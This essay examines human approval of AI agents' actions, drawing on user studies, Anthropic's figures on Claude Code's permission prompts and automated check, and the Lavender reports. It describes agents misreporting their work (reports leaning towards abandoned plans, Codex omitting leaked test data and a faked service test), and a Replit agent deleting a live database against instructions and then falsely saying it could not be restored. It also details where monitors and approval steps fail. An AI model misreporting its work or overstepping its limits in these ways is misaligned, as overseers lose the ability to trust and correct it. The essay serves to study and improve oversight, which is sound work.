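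Since the agents could answer nearly all the questions, an approver has good reason to ask some, and she should make them specific, as with human advisers. The researchers had asked each agent to assess the remaining risks before it gave its final report, and the reports still left out much. "Which tests failed, and what did you do about each one?" will probably reveal more than "Are there any risks left?" The 93.6% figure is somewhat optimistic for an approver, because the researchers based their questions on the full record, and she may not know what to ask.

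Reports may be least reliable when the agent has changed course. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat and found that the reports covered a small share of what agents did. The reports matched the work when an agent followed its plan, but leaned towards the plan when the agent departed from it. An approver who had agreed to the plan would then be reassured when she needed a warning. This study and Yang's both draw on SWE-chat, so they are not fully independent evidence about agents in general.

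An agent's report may omit choices that the user would have wanted to make. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, gave Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, an apparent improvement arose because the training data included samples derived from the held-out test data. In another, a test of a connection to an outside service passed because the software reused a stored response and never contacted the service. Codex disclosed none of the five problems when it worked normally, but disclosed all five when the researchers added a tool that made it review its choices against the evidence. Five selected cases can't show how often agents omit such choices, but they show that an agent may have evidence of a problem and still not mention it.

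An agent can also be wrong about whether an action can be undone. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company that sells AI programming tools, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it to make no changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him that the system could not restore the data, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to settings that gave the agent access to live data during development, so the action apparently never reached an approval step. Someone who believed the agent's false statement might still have approved an expensive and unnecessary rebuild. The opposite mistake would be worse, because an approver who wrongly believes that a deletion is reversible has less reason to refuse it.

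### Eighty people and four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen helps people refuse requests like the one to send report.csv. They assigned 80 volunteers to four screens, 20 to each. Each volunteer decided on six legitimate and six unsafe requests from an agent working on e-mail, shared documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions across all volunteers.

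| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the command's exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The exact action, the user's instruction and all earlier events in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
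| Consequence screen | The same facts as the full log, organised around the action's effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

The consequence screen led to 37 fewer unsafe approvals than the bare prompt, and 27 of those came from adding facts rather than organising them. Adding the facts more than doubled the time per decision, and volunteers still had to find the two or three relevant events in the log and connect them.

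The evidence that organising the facts helps is weaker. After adjusting for task type, task length and differences between people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so it includes zero. Legitimate approvals fell by an estimated 1.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5. Volunteers decided about five seconds faster with the consequence screen, though that interval only just excludes zero.

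A larger study could settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about eight points, it would need about 450 unsafe requests per screen instead of 120, and more if each person's decisions tend to be alike. The volunteers were unpaid, were recruited through social media and had no stake in the outcome. Hossain and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. They did not register their analysis in advance, a step that would have prevented them from choosing it after seeing the results.

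The result for the bare prompt may be too favourable. Volunteers who saw it refused 54 unsafe requests, although apparently only 40 of the 120 had a fault visible in the request itself. They refused just ten legitimate requests, so general suspicion doesn't explain the difference. The short descriptions probably contained hints that a real agent's prompt might lack.

The consequence screen did no better than the full log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. One sentence about the effect may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

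Half the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than most approvers would see. If 1 request in 100 were unsafe and the approval rates stayed the same, replacing the full log with the consequence screen would stop about 8 more unsafe actions per 10,000 requests and cause about 165 more needless refusals. The change would be worthwhile only if an unsafe approval did at least 20 times as much harm as a needless refusal, which is plausible for leaked financial data but not for a badly formatted calendar entry.

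### More confidence without more accuracy

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how people check an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, a participant asked the agent to order a pizza and added two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two.

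In the second study, 12 people judged the agent's answers using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Several accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, even though a sensible plan doesn't show that the agent carried out each step correctly.

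The researchers then built a screen that linked the checklist to the log and to screenshots, and tested it with another 12 people. Each person judged four answers with the new screen and four with an ordinary log.

| | Ordinary log | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

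The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more right answers. They found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but the interval around that estimate includes zero. Their confidence when they missed an error rose by 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect but is based on only 22 judgements.

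The green ticks on the checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet a requirement, the screen showed a tick beside it. The new screen made the agent's account easier to read but gave people no independent source to check it against. Hossain's consequence screen looks similar, but it used recorded events instead of the agent's account.

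In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people can check the work itself. They asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

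Participants readily identified the visible defects because a comment explained the problem and they could not submit the work until the tests passed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation would therefore learn little about which approvals to re-examine by asking approvers how confident they were.

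Few of the failures came from doing nothing. The researchers traced how far each person got with a silent defect:

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |

In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the total should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge could not have revealed it. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, but this left the choice of what to test to the agent that had made the mistake.

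Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

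### What an approval screen should show

These studies suggest five things to put in front of the approver. For the request to send report.csv, they might look like this.

| Part of the screen | Invented example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original instruction, word for word | "Send the auditor summary totals only" | The approver may misremember what the user allowed |
| The exact action, from a recorder that the agent cannot write to | Send report.csv to the auditor's address | The agent may describe the action wrongly |
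| The combined effect of this action and earlier ones | The auditor would receive raw invoice rows | The approver may not connect events in a long log |
| Links to source records | The log entries for selecting the rows and writing the file | The statement of the effect may be wrong |
| Gaps, marked as gaps | No record of changes to the file between 2:10 and 2:25 p.m. | The approver may take missing evidence for reassurance |

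The recorder has to sit between the agent and its tools so that it can log each command as it runs, regardless of how the agent describes it. It also has to limit each approval to the exact command shown to the approver. If the agent then changes the recipient or the file, the system should ask for approval again.

To state the combined effect, the software has to know where each file came from. In Hossain's design, the set of sources *L* for a new file *z*′ includes all the sources of every file the agent used to make it:

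*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

If the agent copies raw rows into a draft and then copies the draft into report.csv, the rows remain among the sources of report.csv, whatever the file is called. This rule is cautious, since a harmless file of totals computed from the raw rows also has them among its sources. The software therefore also needs a record of what the agent did with the rows. Otherwise, it would raise the same concern about the file that the user asked for.

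The wording of the effect also matters. Hossain's screen showed that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but it didn't label this a violation, so the approver still had to compare the effect with the user's instruction. For longer chains, a short list of the files the data passed through would probably work better than a single sentence.

Items the agent didn't check need their own label because a tick or a blank can't distinguish "checked and fine" from "not checked". One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin's second study preferred the checklist because the other summaries sounded confident when the agent had failed to find the information.

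### Whether the screen only moves the problem

A sentence about the combined effect is itself a situation report, so an approver who believes it is trusting the software that wrote it instead of the agent. A mistake stated confidently there could produce the automation bias that the screen was meant to prevent. Hossain and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the approver can check each statement against the events behind it, and that the screen shows when evidence is missing. The recorder is also a better source than the agent in one respect, because planted text can mislead the agent without changing the recorder's log.

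That reply holds only if approvers open the links. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants did not look at every screenshot behind a claim but still thought they had checked thoroughly. Hossain's volunteers saw only correct statements, so their results can't show how many people would notice a wrong one.

The software can also miss violations. In a separate test on 120 unsafe requests, Hossain's monitor detected 107, missed 7 and reported too little evidence to judge the other 6. If approvers refused 75.8% of the detected requests, as the volunteers did, and approved all the others, they would approve about 32% of unsafe requests, almost the same as with the full log. If they also refused 75.8% of the six that the monitor could not judge, the figure would fall to 29%. When parts of the record were missing, the monitor detected 64% of cumulative violations instead of 86%.

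Other monitors show that checking the claims in an agent's report is much easier to automate than finding choices the agent never mentioned. Yang and colleagues built a monitor that compares each claim with the log, and it found 87% of the false or unsupported claims. The same AI model found 60% when simply asked to look for such claims. To test how well AI models find unmentioned choices, Sun and colleagues gave eight of them the records of 100 real sessions, and the models pointed to the right evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. Organising the records by activity raised this to between 37% and 61%. The FBI's Woods procedures were also better suited to checking stated claims than to finding omissions.

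Some requests need no human judgement. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions by itself, one agent's unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, and another's fell from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Both agents ran on small AI models, weak by 2026 standards, so a more capable agent might find routes that the monitor doesn't track.

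Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person the requests the monitor can't judge, with a note of what evidence is missing. In their test of 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests, a person would have received 8. The approver would have had time to examine each one properly, but the seven violations the monitor missed would have gone ahead without human review.

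## Limiting how many requests each approver gets

Hossain's monitor would have sent only 8 of 240 requests to a person. Most approvers get a much larger share and have far less time for each. An approver with 30 minutes a day for 100 requests has 18 seconds for each one, including the time to open it and click a button.

An approver who has 18 seconds for a request can do little more than read a short description. Hossain's volunteers spent about that long on the bare prompt and approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They spent 33 seconds on the consequence screen, and at that pace an approver could get through 54 requests in half an hour. If each request needed a five-minute phone call, she could get through six.

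An organisation can set a limit by dividing the approver's available time by the time a proper check takes. If it sends her more requests than that, she has to skip some checks, even if the rules require them. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. One person approving them all in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have had less than 90 seconds for each.

### The reported 20-second reviews in Gaza

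In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's army was using an AI-based system called Lavender to choose people in Gaza to kill. According to the summary in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the system had marked tens of thousands of people as suspects. Early in the war, the army gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

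The IDF denied this in its reply to the Guardian, writing that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists, that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the IDF also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. An IDF spokesman added that the database was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. UPI (2024) found that distinction unclear, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target.

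The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described its rules and the source described what happened in practice. But the 20-second figure is one unnamed person's account of their own work. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites some support for it from an Israeli intelligence officer, who told Middle East Eye in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

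If the source's account is accurate, the check could catch only one kind of mistake, a woman marked as a male fighter. It would pass any male civilian the system had wrongly marked. The Lieber Institute at West Point, which studies the law of war, points out that facial recognition linked to such a system could identify a person, but not establish whether the law protects that person from attack.

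Whether fuller reviews were feasible depended on how many people did them and how soon the army wanted to strike. For a hypothetical list of 20,000 people, reviewing each person for 20 seconds would take about 111 hours in total. Spending an hour on each would take 20,000 hours, or two working weeks for 250 analysts.

### How people get used to prompts

Extra time doesn't help an approver who has stopped reading. Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps recurring. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on security warnings, describes an experiment in which people looked at a message for about 15 seconds the first time and about 2 seconds after three exposures. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) report that brain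 imaging shows a similar decline.

People do heed some warnings, however. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome.

| Warning | Firefox users who continued anyway | Chrome users who continued anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The site spreads malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site imitates another to steal information | 9.1% | 18.0% |
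| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% (test version) | 70.2% |

The first two warnings were almost always right, and most people obeyed them. The third often appeared on harmless sites that were badly set up, so continuing was often reasonable. It was by far the most common warning in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt found signs that people pay less attention to warnings they see often, but they could not rule out other differences between the browsers as the explanation.

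An approval rate depends partly on how often people are asked. Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. If someone left one suspicious site and visited another nine times, Firefox would record one approval in two decisions (50%) and Chrome would record nine in ten (90%) for the same behavior.

### Why people miss rare faults

Even a fresh and willing approver is less likely to report a fault when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like screening bags at an airport. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Wolfe and his colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "no" give up each search a little sooner.

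Training doesn't remove the effect, as Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. The effect may be much larger for the rarest faults. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for forbidden items in a game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

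*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people could tell targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but were much less willing to say a target was there. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true effect may be smaller than the published one, because the smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The effect was larger when experimenters told people after every picture whether they were right. Approvers seldom get such feedback, so they may be less affected.

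Some reluctance to refuse is reasonable when faults are rare. Let *p* be the share of requests that are unsafe, and let an unsafe approval do *L* times as much harm as a needless refusal. The approver should refuse when the likelihood ratio of what she sees is greater than

(1 − *p*) / (*pL*).

If half the requests are unsafe and both mistakes are equally harmful, this threshold is 1. If 1 request in 100 is unsafe, it rises to 99, so an approver who just wants to be right as often as possible will allow almost everything. But if approving an unsafe request is also 99 times as harmful as refusing a safe one, the threshold returns to 1, and she should be as suspicious as if half the requests were unsafe. She may mistakenly adjust for how rare unsafe requests are without also adjusting for how harmful it is to approve one.

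Some misses happen because people answer too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the tool search with 20 people and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%. People had seen many of the tools but answered "no" out of habit. An approval step could give approvers a similar chance to reverse a decision by waiting a few seconds before it carries out an approved action. The delay would probably help less with slower decisions, since these people spent under three seconds on each picture, and it can't help an approver who never saw the fault.

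*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues also tried using two searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly, but neither improved detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also caused more false alarms. A more direct approach is to remove safe requests from the approver's queue, so that unsafe ones make up a larger share of what she sees.

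### Anthropic's figures on developers

Developers who supervise an AI agent get many approval requests, most of them for harmless actions. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to run a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. In an earlier article, Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for single actions.

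The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which uses an AI model to judge each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. The published figures imply this breakdown:

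| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers were worst at catching the commands the automated check missed. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If a tester had reviewed everything the check allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the check alone.

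These results deserve scrutiny because Anthropic published them to justify making the automated check the default, a change it also promotes as a way to get more work done. The testers had little reason to protect the test environment, which contained none of their own projects. In an earlier laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt discuss, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Real developers might therefore refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

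The fall from 17% to 5% is more informative, since every tester worked in the same artificial setting. But Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If the point wasn't random, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. The article also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the testers refused, so it reports only one of the two approval rates.

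The 97% figure alone doesn't prove inattention, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if 1 in 1,000 were dangerous. A developer may also reject a safe plan because she would rather build the program another way, which weakens the comparison with plans. Users' settings are better evidence that prompts wear them out. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Among active command-line users, 43% had written rules that in practice let the agent run almost anything.

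Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

Simon Willison, a software developer, found the result about people easy to believe. He wrote on his weblog that "Confirmation fatigue is real", but pointed out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. In a rough independent comparison, Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests when given a bare prompt, but they made only 12 decisions each and half of the requests were unsafe. Research on habituation and rare targets would predict a rate higher than 13.6% under those conditions, but the tasks were too different to show how much of the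 gap those effects explain.

### Approving plans

An approver who gets one plan instead of 50 commands can spend several minutes on it. She also sees it before the agent has done any work, when changing course is easy. Plan approval is therefore a good way to check whether the agent has understood the task.

A plan can't include facts that nobody has discovered yet, and agents depart from their plans, so approval of a plan should come with limits, such as which folders the agent may change, whom it may contact and how much it may spend. Software can enforce those limits and ask for a new approval when the agent tries to exceed them.

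This arrangement fails if the limits are too wide. A developer who lets an agent run any Python program has allowed nearly everything, because such a program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The reported general approval to adopt Lavender's lists had a similar weakness. An officer could have had good reasons to approve the method, but that approval provided no evidence about any particular person on the lists.

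### Sorting by harm and reversibility

An organisation can also let minor actions through without review and save the approver's time for serious ones. Suppose the chance of noticing a visible fault in *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/60), an invented formula in which each extra second helps a little less than the last. With 18 seconds for each of 100 requests, the approver notices 26% of the visible faults. If she spends the same total time on only the ten most serious requests, she has three minutes for each and notices 95% of the visible faults in them. If those ten include 80% of the unsafe requests, she notices 76% of all visible faults. Under these assumptions, reviewing only those ten catches more faults as long as they include more than about 27% of the unsafe requests.

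| | Little harm if wrong | Great harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Let it run and keep a log | Let it run, and have someone review it before the chance to undo it ends |
| Hard to undo | Use an automated check | Ask a person first |

Anthropic sorts Claude Code's actions in a similar way. Claude Code can read and search files without approval. It can also change files within the project without approval, because developers can review and reverse those changes with version control. The automated check examines most other actions, including commands and anything that reaches outside the project.

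Sorting requests fails when they are labeled incorrectly. Someone may think a backup exists when it doesn't, and an agent's claim that an action is reversible doesn't prove it is. An edit that is easy to undo can also cause harm if another program uses the file before anyone reviews it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous requests, found that Anthropic's system missed considerably more than the company had reported, particularly because it didn't check file edits.

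People can also get around a fixed limit by dividing a large action into small ones. If payments under $10,000 skip review, a fraudster can send 20 payments of $9,000. The limit should apply to the running total for each recipient. Someone should also change the categories when a loss shows they were wrong.

### Preventing the worst actions outright

Some actions are so dangerous, and so seldom needed, that nobody should be able to approve them in the ordinary way. When an attack is certain, browsers show an error page that the user can't bypass. In Akhawe and Felt's data, 20% of Chrome's warnings about a site's identity couldn't be bypassed. In Anthropic's automatic mode, the check should never allow an agent to send code or passwords to an outside party. A user who wants to send them has to leave that mode or run the command personally.

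A ban doesn't depend on the approver's attention, so it works as well on the thousandth request as on the first. In the earlier example of 100 requests, refusing everything caused 90 units of harm. If each unsafe approval causes 100 units, an approver who catches 80% of the unsafe requests still causes at least 200 units of harm.

A ban works less well if people often need the banned action, because they will look for a way around it. A developer who can't upload one file may turn off all the checks. An organisation should therefore keep its bans narrow and provide a slower route for real exceptions, such as a request to a second person who isn't under the same deadline. Bans also can't stop dangerous actions that nobody thought to list.

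### Automated review with escalation

Software can review every request and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. Anthropic's earlier article describes a fast first filter that flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then reconsidered the flagged actions, which reduced wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through to 17%.

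Suppose that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and that a person takes 30 seconds over each one she sees.

| Actions the person sees | Harmless | Dangerous | Share that are dangerous | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% | 83 hours |
| Those the fast filter flags | 849 | 9.3 | 1.1% | 7 hours |
| Those both stages flag | 40 | 8.3 | 17% | 24 minutes |

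Only the option in the last row fits into half an hour, and it makes dangerous actions common enough among the requests that the approver would expect to find some. But it lets 1.7 dangerous actions go ahead without anyone seeing them. The fast filter alone would let through only 0.7, but the approver would then face hundreds of false alarms and probably miss most of the dangerous actions among them. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

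The automated check partly avoids relying on the agent's own account because it reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a dangerous action. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant and could settle that question in seconds, so doubts about consent are good ones to escalate.

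After a block, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer method, and it returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This reduces interruptions, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between them. But it also gives the agent several tries. If an agent kept proposing equally dangerous commands and each had an independent 11% chance of passing, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of the first three got through. The risk would be lower if the agent looked for a safer method as instructed, but for actions that are hard to undo, an organisation could escalate to a person after the first block.

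Escalation can also create automation bias. An approver who sees only requests that software has flagged may refuse them all without reading them, or start to assume that anything the software didn't flag is safe. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such changes should go to a person even when the automated check finds nothing wrong.

On some days more requests will arrive than the approver has time to examine, and the organisation has to decide beforehand what happens to the rest. For serious actions, the safest rule is to hold the requests or send them to another approver who has time. If the software instead releases every request nobody has examined by the end of the day, an attacker can get a dangerous one through by sending it with a few hundred harmless ones.

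## Testing an approval step and meeting legal requirements

An approver with a manageable workload may still miss dangerous requests, and this seldom shows in ordinary work. After a year without an accident, nobody can tell whether she caught every unsafe request or never received one. An organisation can test her with planted faults, which are harmless requests containing a known fault. The dangerous command that Anthropic showed its 1,053 testers was a planted fault.

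Suppose a water company requires an engineer to approve every closure of a water main. She works from a request form and a map. The company could test her approvals in six stages:

1. Define an unsafe request in writing. Here, a closure is unsafe if it would leave a clinic or a fire hydrant without water. Two people who won't take the test should agree on the right answer to every test request.
2. Prepare unsafe requests with all four kinds of fault.
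3. Prepare legitimate requests, including some that look unusual, so that an approver can't score well by refusing anything strange.
4. Mix the test requests into her ordinary work. She should know that the company runs tests, but not which requests they are.
5. Record her decision, then stop the test request before anyone acts on it.
6. Calculate the unsafe and legitimate approval rates, and trace each unsafe approval to the report or to the approver.

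| Fault | Planted example | Where the testers put it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The main supplies a dialysis clinic, which the form doesn't mention | Customer records |
| Out of date | The map shows a bypass pipe that the company has since removed | Map archive |
| Wrong | The form names valve 14, but the leak is beside valve 41 | Repair crew's job sheet |
| Contradicted | The form describes the backup main as working, but a crew member has reported it leaking | Repair crew's log |

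If testers type a fault straight into the form, the engineer can always see it, so the test measures only detection. To measure coverage as well, they have to put the fault in a source record and see whether any sign of it reaches the form. They should use a copy of the records. They should also brief anyone the engineer might phone to check, so that she gets a consistent answer.

Test data can be dangerous if it reaches live systems, as NORAD's training tape did in November 1979. The system should therefore block a test request from being carried out, whatever the approver decides, and someone should check that the block works before the test. Armed forces should run these tests in exercises, because a test strike could kill people if the block failed.

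### Tracing each miss

The person who planted a fault is a poor judge of whether the approver could have seen it, because a fault looks obvious to anyone who already knows about it. A fairer method is to give the same form to several other engineers, allow them plenty of time, and tell them that it may contain a fault but not what the fault is. If none of them finds it, the approver missed it because the report did not make it visible.

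Suppose the water company plants 40 faults and gets these results:

| Fault | Planted | Visible on the form | Caught | Approved because not visible | Approved although visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Out of date | 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong | 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Contradicted | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 6 |

Coverage is 50%, detection is 70% and the unsafe approval rate is 65%. The engineer missed most of the old maps even though their dates were on the form, so the company should make the dates easier to notice. If she then caught all nine visible ones, unsafe approvals would fall from 26 to 21. Adding customer records and crew logs to the form would help more. If the faults in all 20 incomplete and contradicted requests were then visible on the form, and she caught 70% of them, unsafe approvals would fall to 18.

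An approver sometimes refuses a request that has no visible fault. The company should count these refusals separately and ask her why she refused. If she phoned the repair crew, other approvers could do the same. If she was just suspicious, she probably also refuses many legitimate requests.

### False threats in airport baggage

Many airports already test baggage screeners with planted faults. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag's image again without the projection; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

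In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projected threat images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. They compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the X-ray. Screeners found 79% of these items. A threat image projection score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of finding an item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

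The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners find. The hit rate was higher for projections than for the covert tests, which suggests projections are easier to spot. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a moderate correlation between results on the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

Some projections look artificial. A bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, or seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 screeners search for threats in images from a large airport. About one projection in six had such a flaw. The odd angles made threats easier to find, while objects that passed through each other had no detectable effect. Riz à Porta and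 colleagues estimate that without the odd angles, screeners at that airport would have missed 12.8% of projections instead of 11.7%.

That difference is small, but a planted payment request with an unusual layout could be much easier to recognise. The flaws were also more common when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray (about 45%) than into a bag (about 7%). Testers can therefore avoid many of them by choosing where to plant a fault.

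Screeners may also come to recognise the stored images. At the airport in Buser's study, TIP scores rose over the four years, while staff replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The data can't show whether the screeners became better at finding threats or just more familiar with the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the test also became worse at distinguishing between them. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate nears 90%.

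Airports also hope that projections keep screeners alert by making threats less rare and giving regular feedback. Research on rare targets makes this plausible, but the rising scores don't prove it because the study had no comparison group without TIP. Projections could even make screeners less careful, because a screener who has only ever seen fake threats may assume that a bag is safe once she learns it contains no projection. Tests of an approval step could have the same effect, so approvers should expect someone to investigate any request they refuse, whether or not it turns out to be a test.

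TIP usually measures how often screeners catch threats but not how often they wrongly reject harmless bags, and an approval test needs both. The system in Buser's study recorded how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained liquids or electronics that broke the rules, so the researchers couldn't calculate a false alarm rate. A screener who rejected nearly every bag could have had an excellent TIP score. An approval test avoids this problem if it includes requests that the testers know are legitimate.

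Projections also measure only detection, because the threat is always in the image. Covert tests come closer to testing the whole system, since an object may be hard to see in its X-ray. After each covert test, the airport's quality-control team reviewed the stored image and re-rated the test's difficulty. Other organisations could trace the causes of their misses in the same way.

### How many planted faults are enough

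If an approver misses a share *m* of faults, and each miss is independent, she catches all *n* planted faults with probability

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If her miss rate were 10% or more, she would catch all of 29 faults at most 4.7% of the time. A perfect score on 29 faults is therefore enough to say with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 10%. A perfect score on 28 is not enough, because with a miss rate of 10% she would get one 5.2% of the time.

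| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed if she misses none | If she misses one | If she misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The testers should choose the number of faults before they start. If they keep adding faults until the result looks good, the 95% no longer holds.

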